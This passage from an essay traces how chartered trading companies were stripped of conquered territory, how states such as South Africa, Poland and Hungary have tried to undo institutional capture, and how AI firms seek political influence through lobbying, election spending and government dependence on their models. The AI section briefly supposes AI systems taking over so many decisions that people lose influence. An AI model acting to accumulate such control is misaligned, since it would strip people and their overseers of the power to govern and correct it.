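The revolution of 1688 strengthened Parliament and replaced James II, who had supported both the Royal African Company and the East India Company. Pettigrew and Van Cleve argue in *Parting Companies* that the court decisions that followed hurt both companies but did not settle the fate of their monopolies, although historians have often credited the courts with destroying the African one. Both companies could still, for example, sue interlopers for damages or make them post large bonds before sailing. The two companies fared differently mainly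 because of what they could offer the state. The East India Company had the beginnings of a territorial government in Asia, supplied military goods at home and lent the government money. The African company had no comparable government abroad and many enemies, including Caribbean planters who wanted more enslaved people at lower prices.

In 1698 Parliament opened the African trade to private merchants, who paid a duty of 10 per cent towards the Royal African Company's forts. Even with this money the company could not compete. By 1712 it owed so much that Parliament passed an act letting most of its creditors bind the rest to a settlement. From 1730 the government had to pay £10,000 a year for the forts, and in 1732 the company resolved that it would no longer ship enslaved people to the Caribbean itself. Parliament dissolved the company in 1752 and gave the forts to a new association of merchants.

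This was the most complete kind of removal, since the company lost its monopoly, its trade and eventually its existence. But private merchants shipped far more Africans into slavery than the company had, with little state oversight. Parliament had ended one group's privilege in the interest of other English merchants, and this repaired none of the harm to the people they enslaved.

Too much royal involvement could also ruin a company. The kings of France, Denmark and Portugal admired the Dutch and English companies but would not give investors control. French kings promised shareholders a monopoly, a say in management and security for their money, then broke each promise. Phillips and Sharman note that French shares became so unattractive that nobles could buy them to pay off fines.

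### Conquests that cost more than they earned

A conquest makes the next one easier only if it leaves the conqueror with a surplus. The Dutch West India Company, founded in 1621, captured the northern half of Portugal's Brazilian territory from 1630 onwards. Defending this land against Portuguese settlers and forces sent from Europe cost more than all the company's profits. Its powerful Amsterdam shareholders concluded that peace would be more profitable than war, and by 1654 the Portuguese had recovered all of the territory.

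The company never regained its strength. It had to raise new capital in 1674 and started again as a slave trader. Polónia and Antunes's *Mechanisms of Global Empire Building* describes the Dutch Atlantic monopolies of the eighteenth century as often unprofitable. The Dutch state wound up the company in 1792 and took over its remaining territories.

Distance from Europe affected the cost of conquest. Ships could reach much of the Atlantic world in about six weeks, so rival states could easily send troops there, and governments at home could use a company in their own wars. The companies in Asia were safer from both dangers until the middle of the eighteenth century. Bengal was also a much richer prize than Brazil. An account that reached London in 1768 put the East India Company's net revenue from its new territories at more than £2 million a year after military costs, but within five years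 the company needed more.

### The crisis of 1772 and the first reforms

On paper the Company could easily afford its obligations. Smith added other revenues of £439,000 and trading profits of at least £400,000 to the figure for 1768, for a total of almost £2.9 million a year. Its yearly payment of £400,000 to the British government and a planned rise of £208,000 in its dividends came to £608,000, about a fifth of its supposed income.

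But the revenue estimate came before the famine of 1770, and the Company's employees in India spent freely. They also paid for goods with more than £1.2 million in bills that the directors in London had to honour. A British banking crisis in 1772 made it hard to borrow. The Company fell behind on its payments to the Treasury and its customs duties, cut its dividend to 6 per cent and asked the government for a loan of £1.4 million.

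The request gave Parliament leverage it had lacked in 1767, when ministers had tried to claim the revenue of Bengal. The Regulating Act of 1773 put the Company's separate Indian governments under a governor-general and a council of four at Calcutta, and Parliament itself named the first five men. The act also created a supreme court whose judges the Crown would appoint. It raised the stock a shareholder needed in order to vote from £500 to £1,000, required shareholders to hold purchased stock for a year before voting it, and lengthened directors' terms from one year to four.

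Smith thought these reforms left the main problem untouched. In a December 1782 letter quoted in Standard Ebooks' *Editor’s Introduction*, he told his publisher that he was adding a history of Britain's trading companies to the third edition of his book. By the time the edition appeared in 1784, the Company was again asking for help to avoid bankruptcy.

At a dividend of 6 per cent, £1,000 of Company stock earned £60 a year. It also carried a vote in the election of directors, who chose the Company's officials in India, and one good post for a nephew could be worth far more than the dividend. Smith argued that many people therefore bought stock for influence over "the appointment of the plunderers of India", and cared little about the Company's profits and less about how it governed. He thought stricter voting rules would not fix this, because richer shareholders also wanted posts for their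 relatives. He also criticised a plan to give the Treasury three quarters of any surplus, since employees would have even less reason to save money that would go to somebody else.

Adam Smith concluded that the East India Company was "altogether unfit to govern" its territories. He thought a new company that opened a risky trade might deserve a monopoly for a fixed number of years, but that the government should then take over any necessary forts, pay for them and open the trade to everyone. *Adam Smith on the Wretched Spirit of Monopoly* treats ending the monopoly as a precondition for reforming the Company's administration in India. Parliament instead regulated the government of India in 1773 and left the monopoly alone for another forty years.

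### Fox, Burke and Pitt

In November 1783 Charles James Fox, a leading minister, introduced a bill to put the Company under seven commissioners named in the bill. They would have run the Company for four years and controlled its appointments. According to the bill's full title, given in *Substance of the speech of the Right Honourable Charles James Fox*, this was "for the benefit of the proprietors and of the public".

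The politician Edmund Burke defended the bill in a speech published as *Mr. Burke's Speech, on the 1st December 1783*. The Company's supporters said that Parliament could not take away rights it had granted by charter. Burke replied that the Company's charter, unlike Magna Carta, created power rather than restraining it, and that any power over other people was a trust for their benefit. He argued that Parliament could end such a trust if the abuse affected something important, was serious in itself, was habitual, and could not be cured while the institution kept its existing form. He went through the Company's treatment of Indian rulers, farmers and merchants to show that its abuses met all four conditions.

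Burke's conditions are a usable test of when to replace an institution instead of reforming it, but they do not settle who should take over. All seven commissioners supported Fox's coalition. Opponents argued that Fox was seizing the patronage of India for his own party, which would keep it even if it lost office. Burke later answered that the bill created no new power and only took an old one from people who had abused it. This did not answer the objection, because control of the Company's patronage could have helped a party win elections in Britain. George III let it be known that he would regard any lord who voted for the bill as an enemy. The House of Lords rejected it by 95 votes to 76, and the king dismissed the government.

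The new prime minister, William Pitt, met the objection by dividing the power. His India Act of 1784 gave the Board of Control, made up of ministers and other senior politicians, authority over the Company's government, wars and revenue. The directors kept control of trade and most appointments. The Act also limited unprovoked wars.

The Board's handling of the Arcot debts soon showed that it had political friends of its own. Burke also led the impeachment of Warren Hastings, the first governor-general, but the trial lasted seven years and ended in acquittal in 1795. The Company kept expanding, and by 1815 it had a quarter of a million soldiers and claimed supremacy across the subcontinent. The reforms had made it more accountable to ministers in London, who wanted India better governed but had little wish to return any of it.

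### From monopoly to Crown rule

The Company now had to ask Parliament to renew its charter every twenty years. In 1813 Parliament opened the India trade to other British merchants but let the Company keep its monopolies on tea and on trade with China. In 1833 it ended those too and told the Company to stop trading. Blumlo links this to a change in British ideas about what belonged to government and what to private business. In 1853 Parliament replaced the directors' patronage with competitive examinations, which removed the incentive that Smith had thought could not be corrected.

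After 1833 the Company was in effect a contractor that governed India for the state. But Parliament guaranteed its shareholders 10.5 per cent a year on £6 million of stock, to be paid from Indian taxes. That came to £630,000 a year, or about £25 million over the next four decades.

In May 1857 Indian soldiers in the Company's Bengal army rebelled and marched to Delhi, where they proclaimed the Mughal emperor, Bahadur Shah, their ruler. People in Awadh, which the Company had annexed the year before, joined them. British forces retook Delhi in September and exiled the emperor to Burma. Parliament then passed the Government of India Act, and on 1 November 1858 the Crown took over the Company's territories and army. The Company did little more than pay dividends until the government bought out its stock at twice the face value and dissolved it on 1 June 1874.

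The British state took about a century to remove the Company, from the Regulating Act to the dissolution. Like the Company's rise, its removal was gradual, and several of the steps came when it needed money or a new charter. By 1858 the directors had already lost their trade, their patronage and the final say over policy, so they had little left to resist with.

The rebels of 1857 tried to restore Indian rulers to power, and their failure led directly to Crown rule. Neither the Mughals nor the rulers of Awadh got their thrones back. The princes who still had territory gained some security, since Queen Victoria promised to honour their treaties and annex no more land. Crown rule improved government only slightly. Examinations produced better-qualified officials, but Indians had almost no say in choosing or dismissing them. The government also charged India for suppressing the rebellion, and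 a famine in 1876–78 killed several million people.

### Three other endings

Three other companies gave up large territories in quite different circumstances.

| Company | What triggered the ending | Who paid | Who received the power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch East India Company, 1796–99 | War losses and debt, then a revolution at home | The Dutch state, which took on the debts | The Dutch state |
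| Hudson's Bay Company, 1869–70 | Fear of American expansion and pressure for settlement | Canada, £300,000 | Canada |
| British South Africa Company, 1923–24 | Persistent losses and settlers' demands for self-government | Britain, £3.75 million, with £2 million coming from Southern Rhodesia | White settlers in the south, the British Colonial Office in the north |

By the late eighteenth century the Dutch East India Company ruled more people in Asia than lived in the Netherlands. According to Phillips and Sharman, for most of that century its territories cost more to administer than its trade brought in. Blumlo also cites the declining spice trade and competition from the French and British. In a war with Britain in 1780–84, the company lost ships and cargoes it could not spare. In 1795 Dutch revolutionaries took power with the help of a French army. They replaced the company's directors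 in 1796 and let its charter lapse at the end of 1799, by which time it owed more than 100 million guilders.

The end of the company brought little improvement for Javanese farmers. After the Napoleonic Wars the Netherlands governed Java directly, and from 1830 it required villages to grow coffee, sugar and other crops for export. The profits went to the Dutch treasury and helped pay off the national debt, which included the company's debts.

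The Hudson's Bay Company lasted longer by staying small. It traded furs across a territory that eventually covered a twelfth of the world's land, but Smith reported that it employed no more than about 120 people in its settlements and had a capital of at most £110,000. He thought a company with so few shareholders might be managed almost as carefully as a private partnership. The company was profitable, but it lost the right to govern its territory because it discouraged settlers, and after the American Civil War politicians in London and Canada feared that the United States would move into the empty-looking land.

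The bargain was generous to the company, which received the £300,000 and kept its trading posts and a claim to one twentieth of the fertile prairie. Nobody had consulted the people who lived there. At Red River the Métis, a people of mixed Indigenous and European descent, formed their own government under Louis Riel and delayed the transfer. They won the new province of Manitoba, with an elected legislature and a promise of land, but many never received the land. First Nations objected that the company had sold what it did not own. At treaty talks in 1874, the Saulteaux chief Pasqua told Canada's negotiators that his people wanted the £300,000.

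The British South Africa Company, which Cecil Rhodes founded in 1889, conquered what are now Zimbabwe and Zambia and ran them at a loss. It hoped to recover its money by selling land, but in 1918 Britain's Privy Council ruled that the unsold land in Southern Rhodesia belonged to the Crown. Southern Rhodesia had roughly 900,000 inhabitants when its voters, almost all of them white settlers, chose self-government over joining South Africa in a 1922 referendum, by 8,774 votes to 5,989.

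The company gave up governing, which was expensive, but kept the mineral rights. These became very valuable in Northern Rhodesia once copper mining expanded, and the company collected royalties until 1964. The end of company rule did further harm to most people in Southern Rhodesia, where the settlers' parliament reserved about half the land for whites in 1930.

### Who kept the conquered land

In all four cases, power did not immediately return to the people the company had taken it from. The usual summary, that home states removed their companies and kept the conquests, fits the two East India Companies well. It fits the other two less well, because Rupert's Land, the Hudson's Bay Company's territory, went to a self-governing colony and Southern Rhodesia went to its settlers.

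Phillips and Sharman's explanation of why company-states declined also helps explain this outcome. European governments once lacked the money and officials to rule distant places themselves. As they acquired both, they needed the companies less, and they could build on the forts, armies and tax systems the companies had left. The parties strong enough to remove a company therefore usually wanted its territory. Even the Company's critics mostly shared this aim. Smith wanted the government to take over the forts, and Burke, as Colley notes in the London Review of Books, objected to how the Company ruled India, not to the British Empire itself.

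The pattern has exceptions. When an outside opponent defeated a company, as in Taiwan and Brazil, the home state had nothing to keep. A home state could also lose or sell what it had taken over. Britain seized Ceylon and the Cape of Good Hope from the Dutch during the wars of the 1790s and 1800s. Russia sold Alaska, which a chartered company had governed, to the United States in 1867.

Conquerors did sometimes restore old dynasties when it suited them. After killing Tipu Sultan in 1799, the East India Company returned part of Mysore to the Hindu dynasty that his father had displaced. The new ruler was a child who depended on Company troops, and in 1831 the Company took over his administration. The British returned it to his heir in 1881 but continued to supervise him.

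Over a longer period the pattern weakens further. India became independent in 1947, 89 years after the end of Company rule. Indonesia won independence from the Dutch in 1949, and majority rule came to Zambia in 1964 and Zimbabwe in 1980. Mass political movements brought about these changes, along with armed struggle in Indonesia and Zimbabwe. Power went to new national governments instead of the old dynasties. In Canada, the land as a whole never returned to its earlier holders, and First Nations still pursue claims over it in the courts.

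## How far capture has been reversed in present-day states

Governments that removed trading companies mostly kept what the companies had taken. In present-day states, the people who remove a captor are usually voters, judges or members of the captor's own party, and many of them want the institution to work again. The broadest evidence on how often they succeed comes from measures of democracy rather than capture. V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg, combines the judgements of more than 4,000 country experts into democracy scores from 0 to 1. These scores are only a rough guide to gradual capture because they can also fall after a military coup or a foreign occupation.

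### How many declines were reversed

In *When Autocratization is Reversed*, Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (2024) searched electoral democracy scores from 1900 to 2022 for declines followed by recoveries. They date the start of a decline to a drop of at least 0.01 in a country's score in a year, and count the decline only if the total loss reaches 0.10. A recovery needs a gain of the same size. They treat the two as one episode, a democratic turnaround, if the recovery starts within five years of the end of the decline. They admit that the five-year limit is arbitrary, but most countries hold an election within that time, which gives opponents at least one chance to act.

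They found 98 turnarounds in 65 countries, so 48 per cent of the world's 204 completed declines were reversed. The rate was 42 per cent before the mid-1990s and 70 per cent (32 of 46) afterwards. In the version published in 2025, which renames the episodes "U-turns", the overall rate is 52 per cent and the rate for the last 30 years is 73 per cent.

The rate since the mid-1990s leaves out declines that were still under way, of which there were a record 40 in 2022. If all 40 countries recover, the rate will rise to 84 per cent. If none do, it will fall to 37 per cent, lower than in the earlier period.

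Nord and colleagues also found that 93 per cent of turnarounds restored or improved on the earlier level of democracy (90 per cent in the published version). Their test is lenient, since a country passes if it ends less than 0.10 below where it began. A country that fell from 0.80 to 0.50 and climbed back to 0.71 would pass with almost a third of its loss unrecovered. Many countries also had little democracy to restore, since two thirds of turnarounds before the mid-1990s began in autocracies. Of the declines that began in democracies, V-Dem counted 46 per cent as reversed since 1900 and 42 per cent over the last 30 years, so the recent improvement may not extend to them.

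### Recoveries that did not last

In *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025) used the same data to check whether countries that had gone from democracy to authoritarian rule and back kept their regained level of democracy for five years. They did in 81.8 per cent of cases before 1994 and in 10.5 per cent afterwards. Those percentages correspond to 9 of 11 cases and 2 of 19, although the article's text gives totals of 19 and 21. The two later successes were Mali and Malawi, and both stopped being democracies in the sixth year.

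The two studies can classify the same country in opposite ways. Suppose a country's score falls from 0.70 to 0.45, recovers to 0.66 and then slips to 0.60 over the next four years. Nord and colleagues would say the decline was reversed and democracy restored, because they compare the starting level with the level at the end of the improvement. Bianchi and colleagues would say the recovery failed, because they allow a later loss of no more than 0.05 and this country lost 0.06.

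The time window also makes recent recoveries look worse. The data stop in 2022, and Bianchi and colleagues acknowledge they cannot assess five cases that ended that year. Any recovery completed after 2017 had too little time to reach the five-year mark, so their count may treat some of these as failures. Earlier cases were also often of a different kind. The Netherlands regained its democracy when Allied armies drove out the German occupiers, whereas a party that loses an election stays in the country, along with its voters and the judges it appointed.

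Even so, the low survival rate is probably not just an effect of the method, because later events are consistent with it. Zambia's voters removed an increasingly authoritarian president in 2021, and the country was a democracy again by 2022. According to V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026), renewed attacks on rights and media freedom had made it an autocracy again by 2025, although it still technically counted as a U-turn.

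Five years can also be too short to judge that a recovery has failed. In Sri Lanka, Maithripala Sirisena defeated President Mahinda Rajapaksa in 2015 and promised to limit presidential power. In 2018 he dismissed his prime minister and tried to give the post to Mahinda, whose brother Gotabaya won the presidency a year later. That recovery had failed, but protesters drove Gotabaya from office in 2022, voters chose a president from outside the traditional parties in 2024, and by 2025 the country had the highest democracy score in its history.

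Bianchi and colleagues attribute failed recoveries partly to the people a captor leaves behind in courts and agencies, and partly to the motives of the politicians who take over. Opposition alliances include politicians who mainly want power, and a new government inherits any extra powers the old one gave itself. Hakainde Hichilema became president of Zambia after his predecessor had jailed him on false treason charges. He decriminalised criticism of the president, but as the economy struggled his government became less tolerant of dissent and passed an intrusive cybercrime law. Foreign pressure on new governments to keep their promises has also weakened as Western governments have cut their support for democracy abroad.

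### How long high capture lasts

The State Capture Index, introduced by Kaufmann (2024) in *State Capture Matters*, is the first attempt to measure capture itself across most of the world. It covers 172 countries from 1996 to 2022 and averages three percentile ranks. The first covers corruption in courts, legislatures, media and the top of government, the second covers political access and policymaking, and the third covers conditions that favour capture, such as weak regulation and extreme inequality. A higher score means more capture. For 78 of the countries, the rank differed by at least 10 points from their rank on a standard measure of corruption, so the index adds information beyond surveys of bribery.

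Kaufmann's data are much more useful for comparing countries than for timing the end of capture. Each country has nine readings, each averaged over three years. The 2017–19 reading for South Africa combines the last year of Jacob Zuma's presidency with the first two of his successor's. The series ends before the changes of government in Poland and Hungary. Kaufmann also filled some gaps by extending figures from neighbouring years, which makes change look smoother than it was.

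With percentile ranks, a country's position can improve because others got worse, and some countries will always rank among the most captured even if capture declines everywhere. Inequality of income and wealth makes up a sixth of the index and changes slowly, so a country may still look captured after the captor has gone. Two thirds of the index comes from V-Dem's ratings, so it is not an independent check on the research about U-turns.

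Countries that recovered from democratic decline halted it after about four years on average and reversed it after about six. V-Dem reported in January 2025 that, with the possible exception of Bolivia, no democracy had broken down and then regained its former level after a decline of more than ten years. This suggests that capture becomes harder to reverse the longer it lasts, as we would expect if each gain in influence makes the next easier. But declines also last longer where the opposition was weak to begin with, and recovery would have been hard in those countries at any stage.

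### South Africa after Zuma

Cyril Ramaphosa replaced Zuma as president in February 2018 and soon began replacing senior officials. He suspended Tom Moyane, the head of the revenue service, within weeks and dismissed him in November on the advice of the Nugent Commission. In August the Constitutional Court removed Shaun Abrahams as chief prosecutor because Zuma had unlawfully paid Abrahams's predecessor to leave.

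Prosecutors have achieved far less. Ismail reported in September 2025 that Zuma had so far escaped accountability for state capture. He went to prison in 2021, but for refusing to testify to the Zondo Commission. His supporters rioted, more than 300 people died, and he left prison on medical parole after about two months. The United Arab Emirates arrested two of the Gupta brothers in 2022 but declined to extradite them. Malaysia had more success prosecuting Najib Razak, who lost power in the 2018 election and received a twelve-year sentence for his part in the 1MDB scandal, though a royal pardon halved it.

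Zuma also returned to politics. A new party he led came third in the 2024 election with about 15 per cent of the vote. Its members of parliament included John Hlophe, a former judge whom parliament had impeached. When parliament nominated him to the commission that helps to choose judges, the Western Cape High Court blocked the nomination. The courts had resisted Zuma while he was president, and they were evidently still able to restrain his allies.

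Ismail describes the money recovered as limited. Much of it came from companies with other business to protect. The Swiss engineering firm ABB repaid 1.56 billion rand to the electricity company Eskom in 2020, and two years later agreed to pay the state more than R2.5 billion in further reparations. The Guptas' company Oakbay agreed in 2023 to pay R366 million to a state lender that had helped it buy a uranium mine. These sums are small compared with the R57 billion of tainted contracts. Multinationals have more reason to settle than a family living beyond the reach of South African courts, because refusing could lose them contracts and expose them to charges in several countries.

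The revenue service is the clearest case of repair. Edward Kieswetter, who took over in May 2019, brought back a dedicated office for large companies and set out to rebuild the units that Moyane had broken up. Net revenue rose from about R1.29 trillion in 2018/19 to R1.86 trillion in 2024/25, an average of just over 6 per cent a year. The increase shows that collection did not keep deteriorating after Moyane left, but it does not measure how much the service improved, because much of it came from inflation and, in some years, high mineral prices helped.

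Ismail argues that crises can force captured leaders out, but that the conditions that made capture possible seldom change. South Africa only partly fits this pattern. Its courts and revenue service were strong before Zuma, so reformers had something to restore, but the party that had protected him in parliament stayed in government.

### Poland after 2023

The Law and Justice party (PiS) governed Poland from 2015 to 2023. It refused to recognise judges whom the previous parliament had chosen for the Constitutional Tribunal, the court that reviews laws, and appointed its own instead. A law of January 2016 let the treasury minister hire and fire the heads of public television and radio, and dozens of journalists and managers soon lost their jobs. PiS also gave parliament control over most seats on the council that nominates judges, and more than 2,000 judges then received posts or promotions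 through it.

A coalition led by Donald Tusk won the election of October 2023 with 248 of the 460 seats in the lower house. That was enough to govern but not to override a veto by President Andrzej Duda, an ally of PiS. Overriding a veto takes three fifths of the votes, or 276 if every member is present.

Tusk's government took over the public broadcaster within days of taking office. PiS had given a special council, filled mostly with its supporters, the power to choose the broadcaster's managers. The culture minister bypassed the council, dismissed the managers under ordinary company law and appointed new ones, arguing that the state was the sole shareholder. When Duda vetoed money for public media, the minister put the companies into liquidation, which let them keep broadcasting under people he had chosen. Some lawyers who had opposed PiS for years doubted that this was legal.

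The government followed the normal procedure in trying to overhaul the Tribunal and made little progress. Parliament passed two bills. According to Bianchi and colleagues, Duda tried to stop them with his veto and with the Tribunal's help. The government then hoped to win the presidency, but the PiS-backed candidate, Karol Nawrocki, won the June 2025 election by 51 per cent to 49. His term runs until 2030, three years beyond the next parliamentary election.

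Poland's score for liberal democracy fell from 0.82 in 2014 to 0.44 in 2023, then rose to 0.62 in 2024, recovering just under half the loss. In 2025 V-Dem still placed the country below its level ten years earlier and noted that some of PiS's legacy was proving difficult to undo.

### The reformer's dilemma

A captor that expects to lose power can write rules that protect its appointees. Its successor can then obey those rules and leave the appointees in place, or break them and weaken the rule of law it promised to restore.

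Reformers who obey the rules on judges' terms may need longer than one parliament to undo the capture of a court. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal has 15 judges who serve nine years each. If the captor chose all of them and their terms ended at regular intervals, a new parliament would need 4.8 years to replace eight and gain a majority, but a parliament lasts only four years. Reformers who waited for each term to expire would face an election before gaining that majority, and if they lost, the captor's party could begin refilling the seats.

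Delay can also contribute to that defeat. Bianchi and colleagues warn that holdovers can stop a new government from keeping its promises, and that disappointed voters may then return the authoritarian party to power. Nawrocki's victory is consistent with this, although a two-point margin could have many causes.

Reformers can also argue that refusing to recognise some appointments enforces the law rather than breaking it. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights found that a panel of Poland's Constitutional Tribunal had not been a "tribunal established by law", because it included a judge whom PiS had elected to a seat that was already filled.

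Those who favour strict legality reply that every government thinks its own emergency is genuine. If a minister can use company law to replace the managers of public television, a future PiS minister can cite Tusk's government as a precedent for doing the same. PiS voters would also have reason to believe that both sides treat the broadcaster as a prize. Bianchi and colleagues fear that breaking rules to purge a captor's allies could make the next authoritarian turn easier.

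Another objection, a practical one, is that if the appointments of more than 2,000 judges were void, their judgments might be void too. People whom those judges had divorced, acquitted or awarded damages would, through no fault of their own, no longer know whether the rulings were valid.

The case for ignoring the captor's rules is strongest when an appointment was unlawful at the time and an outside court has ruled so, and much weaker when the appointee was lawfully appointed and merely shares the captor's views. Even after a favourable ruling, reformers still have to choose a replacement and may still have to overcome a veto. They can make a contested step less dangerous by giving up what they would gain from it. For example, if a minister removes the captor's managers but lets an independent panel choose their successors, the precedent is less useful to the next captor.

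### Hungary's change of government

Hungary's reformers began with more than two thirds of the seats in parliament, an advantage that Poland's lacked. The Tisza party, led by the former Fidesz insider Péter Magyar, won this majority in April 2026, and Viktor Orbán conceded defeat. The electoral system that Orbán had designed to favour the largest party gave Tisza a much larger share of seats than of votes.

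Fidesz had protected its appointees with long terms and with laws that only a two-thirds majority could change. In 2025, for example, its members of parliament elected a new chief prosecutor to a nine-year term. These protections would have constrained a government with a simple majority, but Magyar's government had a two-thirds majority and could remove them by the same procedure that Fidesz had used to create them.

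He immediately called on the president and other senior officials chosen under Fidesz to resign. He also said he would suspend the public broadcaster's news service until it could report impartially. To reduce dependence on Hungary's own prosecutors, he had promised that the country would join the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which investigates fraud against the European Union's budget. Orbán's government had refused to join.

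The supermajority can rewrite any rule, which largely removes the legal half of the dilemma but also leaves little to stop the government from keeping the powers it inherited. If Tisza's majority replaced one set of loyal judges and prosecutors with another, the institutions would still be captured, even if every step were lawful. A better sign of repair would be if parliament adopted rules that prevent any single party, including Tisza, from filling the courts and the media council alone.

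Hungary is also a severe test of the ten-year pattern. V-Dem dates the country's decline from 2010 and ranks it first among current cases of its type, with a loss of 0.451 on the liberal democracy index by 2025. The election removed the government after sixteen years. It is still uncertain whether repair will follow, and the first comparable scores to cover any of the new government's time in office will not appear until 2027.

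### What came back quickly and what did not

Posts that a new leader could lawfully fill changed hands fastest. Ramaphosa took about nine months to remove Moyane, including a suspension and an inquiry. Budgets can change almost as quickly. A Hungarian government can stop buying advertisements in friendly newspapers as soon as it takes office. Duda's veto of money for Polish public media also took effect at once, though he was the captor's ally and was using the budget against the reformers.

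Officials with fixed terms take much longer to replace. Busisiwe Mkhwebane began a seven-year term as South Africa's Public Protector in October 2016. Parliament voted to remove her in September 2023, about a month before her term ended. The procedure was slow because a watchdog needs protection from politicians it might investigate. Rules that made it easy to remove Mkhwebane would also have made it easier for Zuma to remove her predecessor, Thuli Madonsela, before she published her report on state capture.

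The same contrast appears across countries, but the evidence is mixed. Of the 18 countries that V-Dem classed as becoming more democratic in 2025, 11 had less government censorship than when they began to improve, but only 8 had more independent high courts. V-Dem also finds that freedom of expression often recovers early. Yet public administration had become more impartial in 12 of the countries, more than would be expected if holdover officials resist reform. Eight of the 18 were not recovering from a recent decline, so they may have had fewer such officials.

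Ownership is harder to reverse than an appointment, because a new government cannot simply dismiss an owner. Hungary's new parliament can require the foundation that holds the pro-Fidesz news outlets to meet competition rules, and advertisers can stop buying space in the outlets, but seizing them would give the new government control over much of the press. The readers and reporters of newspapers that closed before the change of government may never come back.

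Lost expertise may take longest to replace. A revenue service can reopen a unit in a month, but it cannot quickly replace investigators who spent years learning how smugglers work. In January 2026, more than seven years after Moyane's dismissal, British American Tobacco announced that it would close its only South African factory, blaming illicit trade, which it estimated at about three quarters of the market. The company has an interest in a high estimate, and a ban on tobacco sales during the 2020 pandemic also helped the smugglers. But the smugglers had become well established while few of Moyane's officials were pursuing them, and the revenue service now had to dislodge them with less experienced staff.

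## What the historical cases imply for AI companies and AI systems

AI could lead to the capture of institutions in three ways. AI companies could steer the governments meant to regulate them. Officials could use AI to escape the control of courts, staff and voters. AI systems could take over so many decisions that people lose influence, even if no company or official gains it. By late 2026, there was plenty of evidence that companies were seeking influence, but much less that officials were using AI to escape control, and very little that AI systems were capturing institutions.

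### What AI companies have tried to buy

In her 2025 essay *The AI Raj*, quoted on the blog (Roughly) Daily, the political scientist Allison Stanger compares technology firms with the East India Company. She argues that each gain in efficiency justified the next transfer of authority to the Company, and that AI firms are now doing in months what took the Company generations. According to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, she expects private power to grow through control of information systems, the use of critical infrastructure as a weapon, and cryptocurrencies that escape public accountability.

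Her main example is the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting office associated with Elon Musk, who also controls the AI developer xAI. DOGE started in early 2025 with access to federal payment systems, supposedly to find waste. Within weeks, its staff could reportedly alter government databases. This fits her account of how one permission leads to another, but DOGE's staff got their access from the president, who could withdraw it, rather than from any company's market power. DOGE is at least as good an example of officials using technology to get around other officials.

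Company spending is easier to document. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, a watchdog's review of official disclosures, found that the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61 per cent more than a year earlier. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reported that Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, the most of any Big Tech firm. Members of Congress had introduced at least 99 AI-related bills for the firms to lobby on. Lobbying does not in itself amount to capture, and some of the firms were asking for more oversight.

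Much larger sums went into the 2026 elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups. Some of these groups were super PACs, which may spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, puts AI super PACs' spending at $79 million across 68 seats in Congress. Leading the Future, a network whose donors included OpenAI's president, wanted light regulation and national rules that would override state laws. A rival network, Public First, had significant backing from Anthropic and wanted stronger safeguards.

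The money bought few visible victories. Groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost, and on the same night voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million and finished with just over $20 million.

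The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Alex Bores, who had helped write the state's AI law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives a slightly lower figure for the two networks' combined spending, $21.3 million.

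If influence had compounded strongly, the industry's early spending should have made its later contests easier, but the biggest network became more cautious. Sledge found that a week before the election, only 5 per cent of the super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. This caution also makes the results a weak test of compounding, because most of the general election money went to candidates who were likely to win anyway. Those candidates may still be grateful, and others who watched the Bores race may decide to leave AI alone. Election results also reveal little about who drafts the details of a regulation.

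The Campaign Legal Center thinks the industry's earlier gifts to Donald Trump's incoming administration clearly led to policies that favored the industry. This claim needs more proof to meet Carpenter and Moss's standard, since an administration that already disliked regulation might have made the same decisions without the gifts.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, sorted a wider range of tactics into 27 mechanisms, including lobbying, sponsored research, exaggerated claims about products, and the "revolving door" between public office and company jobs. They then found 249 instances in 100 news articles. Researchers had collected 25 of the articles because they were about capture, and the other 75 were a sample of Reuters reports from the months around three international AI summits.

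Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the first group of articles and 3 per cent of the second, and the revolving door in 24 and 5 per cent, so how often a tactic appears depends heavily on who chose the articles. The labels were hard to apply. Two people read each article, and before discussion they had named exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35. Birhane and colleagues state that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. Their list is a good guide to where an investigator should look, but some of its entries, such as hype and complaints of unfair treatment, would not by themselves give a company lasting influence over an agency.

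*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that hasty AI laws could lead to capture, because the industry is concentrated, changes quickly and knows more than its regulators. This is a reason to write such laws carefully, not to go without them, since a rule that is only weakly captured still leaves the public better off than no rule.

### Governments that rely on a few suppliers

A government's dependence on a company's products may give that company more lasting influence than campaign money does. The Dispatches opinion article *AI and Its Discontents* predicts that the Trump administration will have to back down in its dispute over AI contracts because Anthropic's model Claude is already deeply embedded in the systems of the government and its suppliers. If so, the administration's position somewhat resembles that of the Indian rulers who paid for East India Company troops and then found it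 too expensive to manage without them.

But the same article reports that xAI quickly agreed to let the military use its Grok model on classified systems. A government that can turn to a second supplier is in a much better position than the Nizam of Hyderabad after he disbanded his French-led army. But the government still depends on a small group of firms, and switching suppliers would not help if they all wanted the same concession.

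The dependence extends to institutions that might otherwise give independent advice. Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, argues that leading universities rely on AI developers for computing power and research credits, and therefore cannot independently govern them. The evidence on all of this is mostly anecdotal. A better measure of dependence would be the time and money an agency would need to replace its main AI supplier.

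### Officials who need fewer supporters

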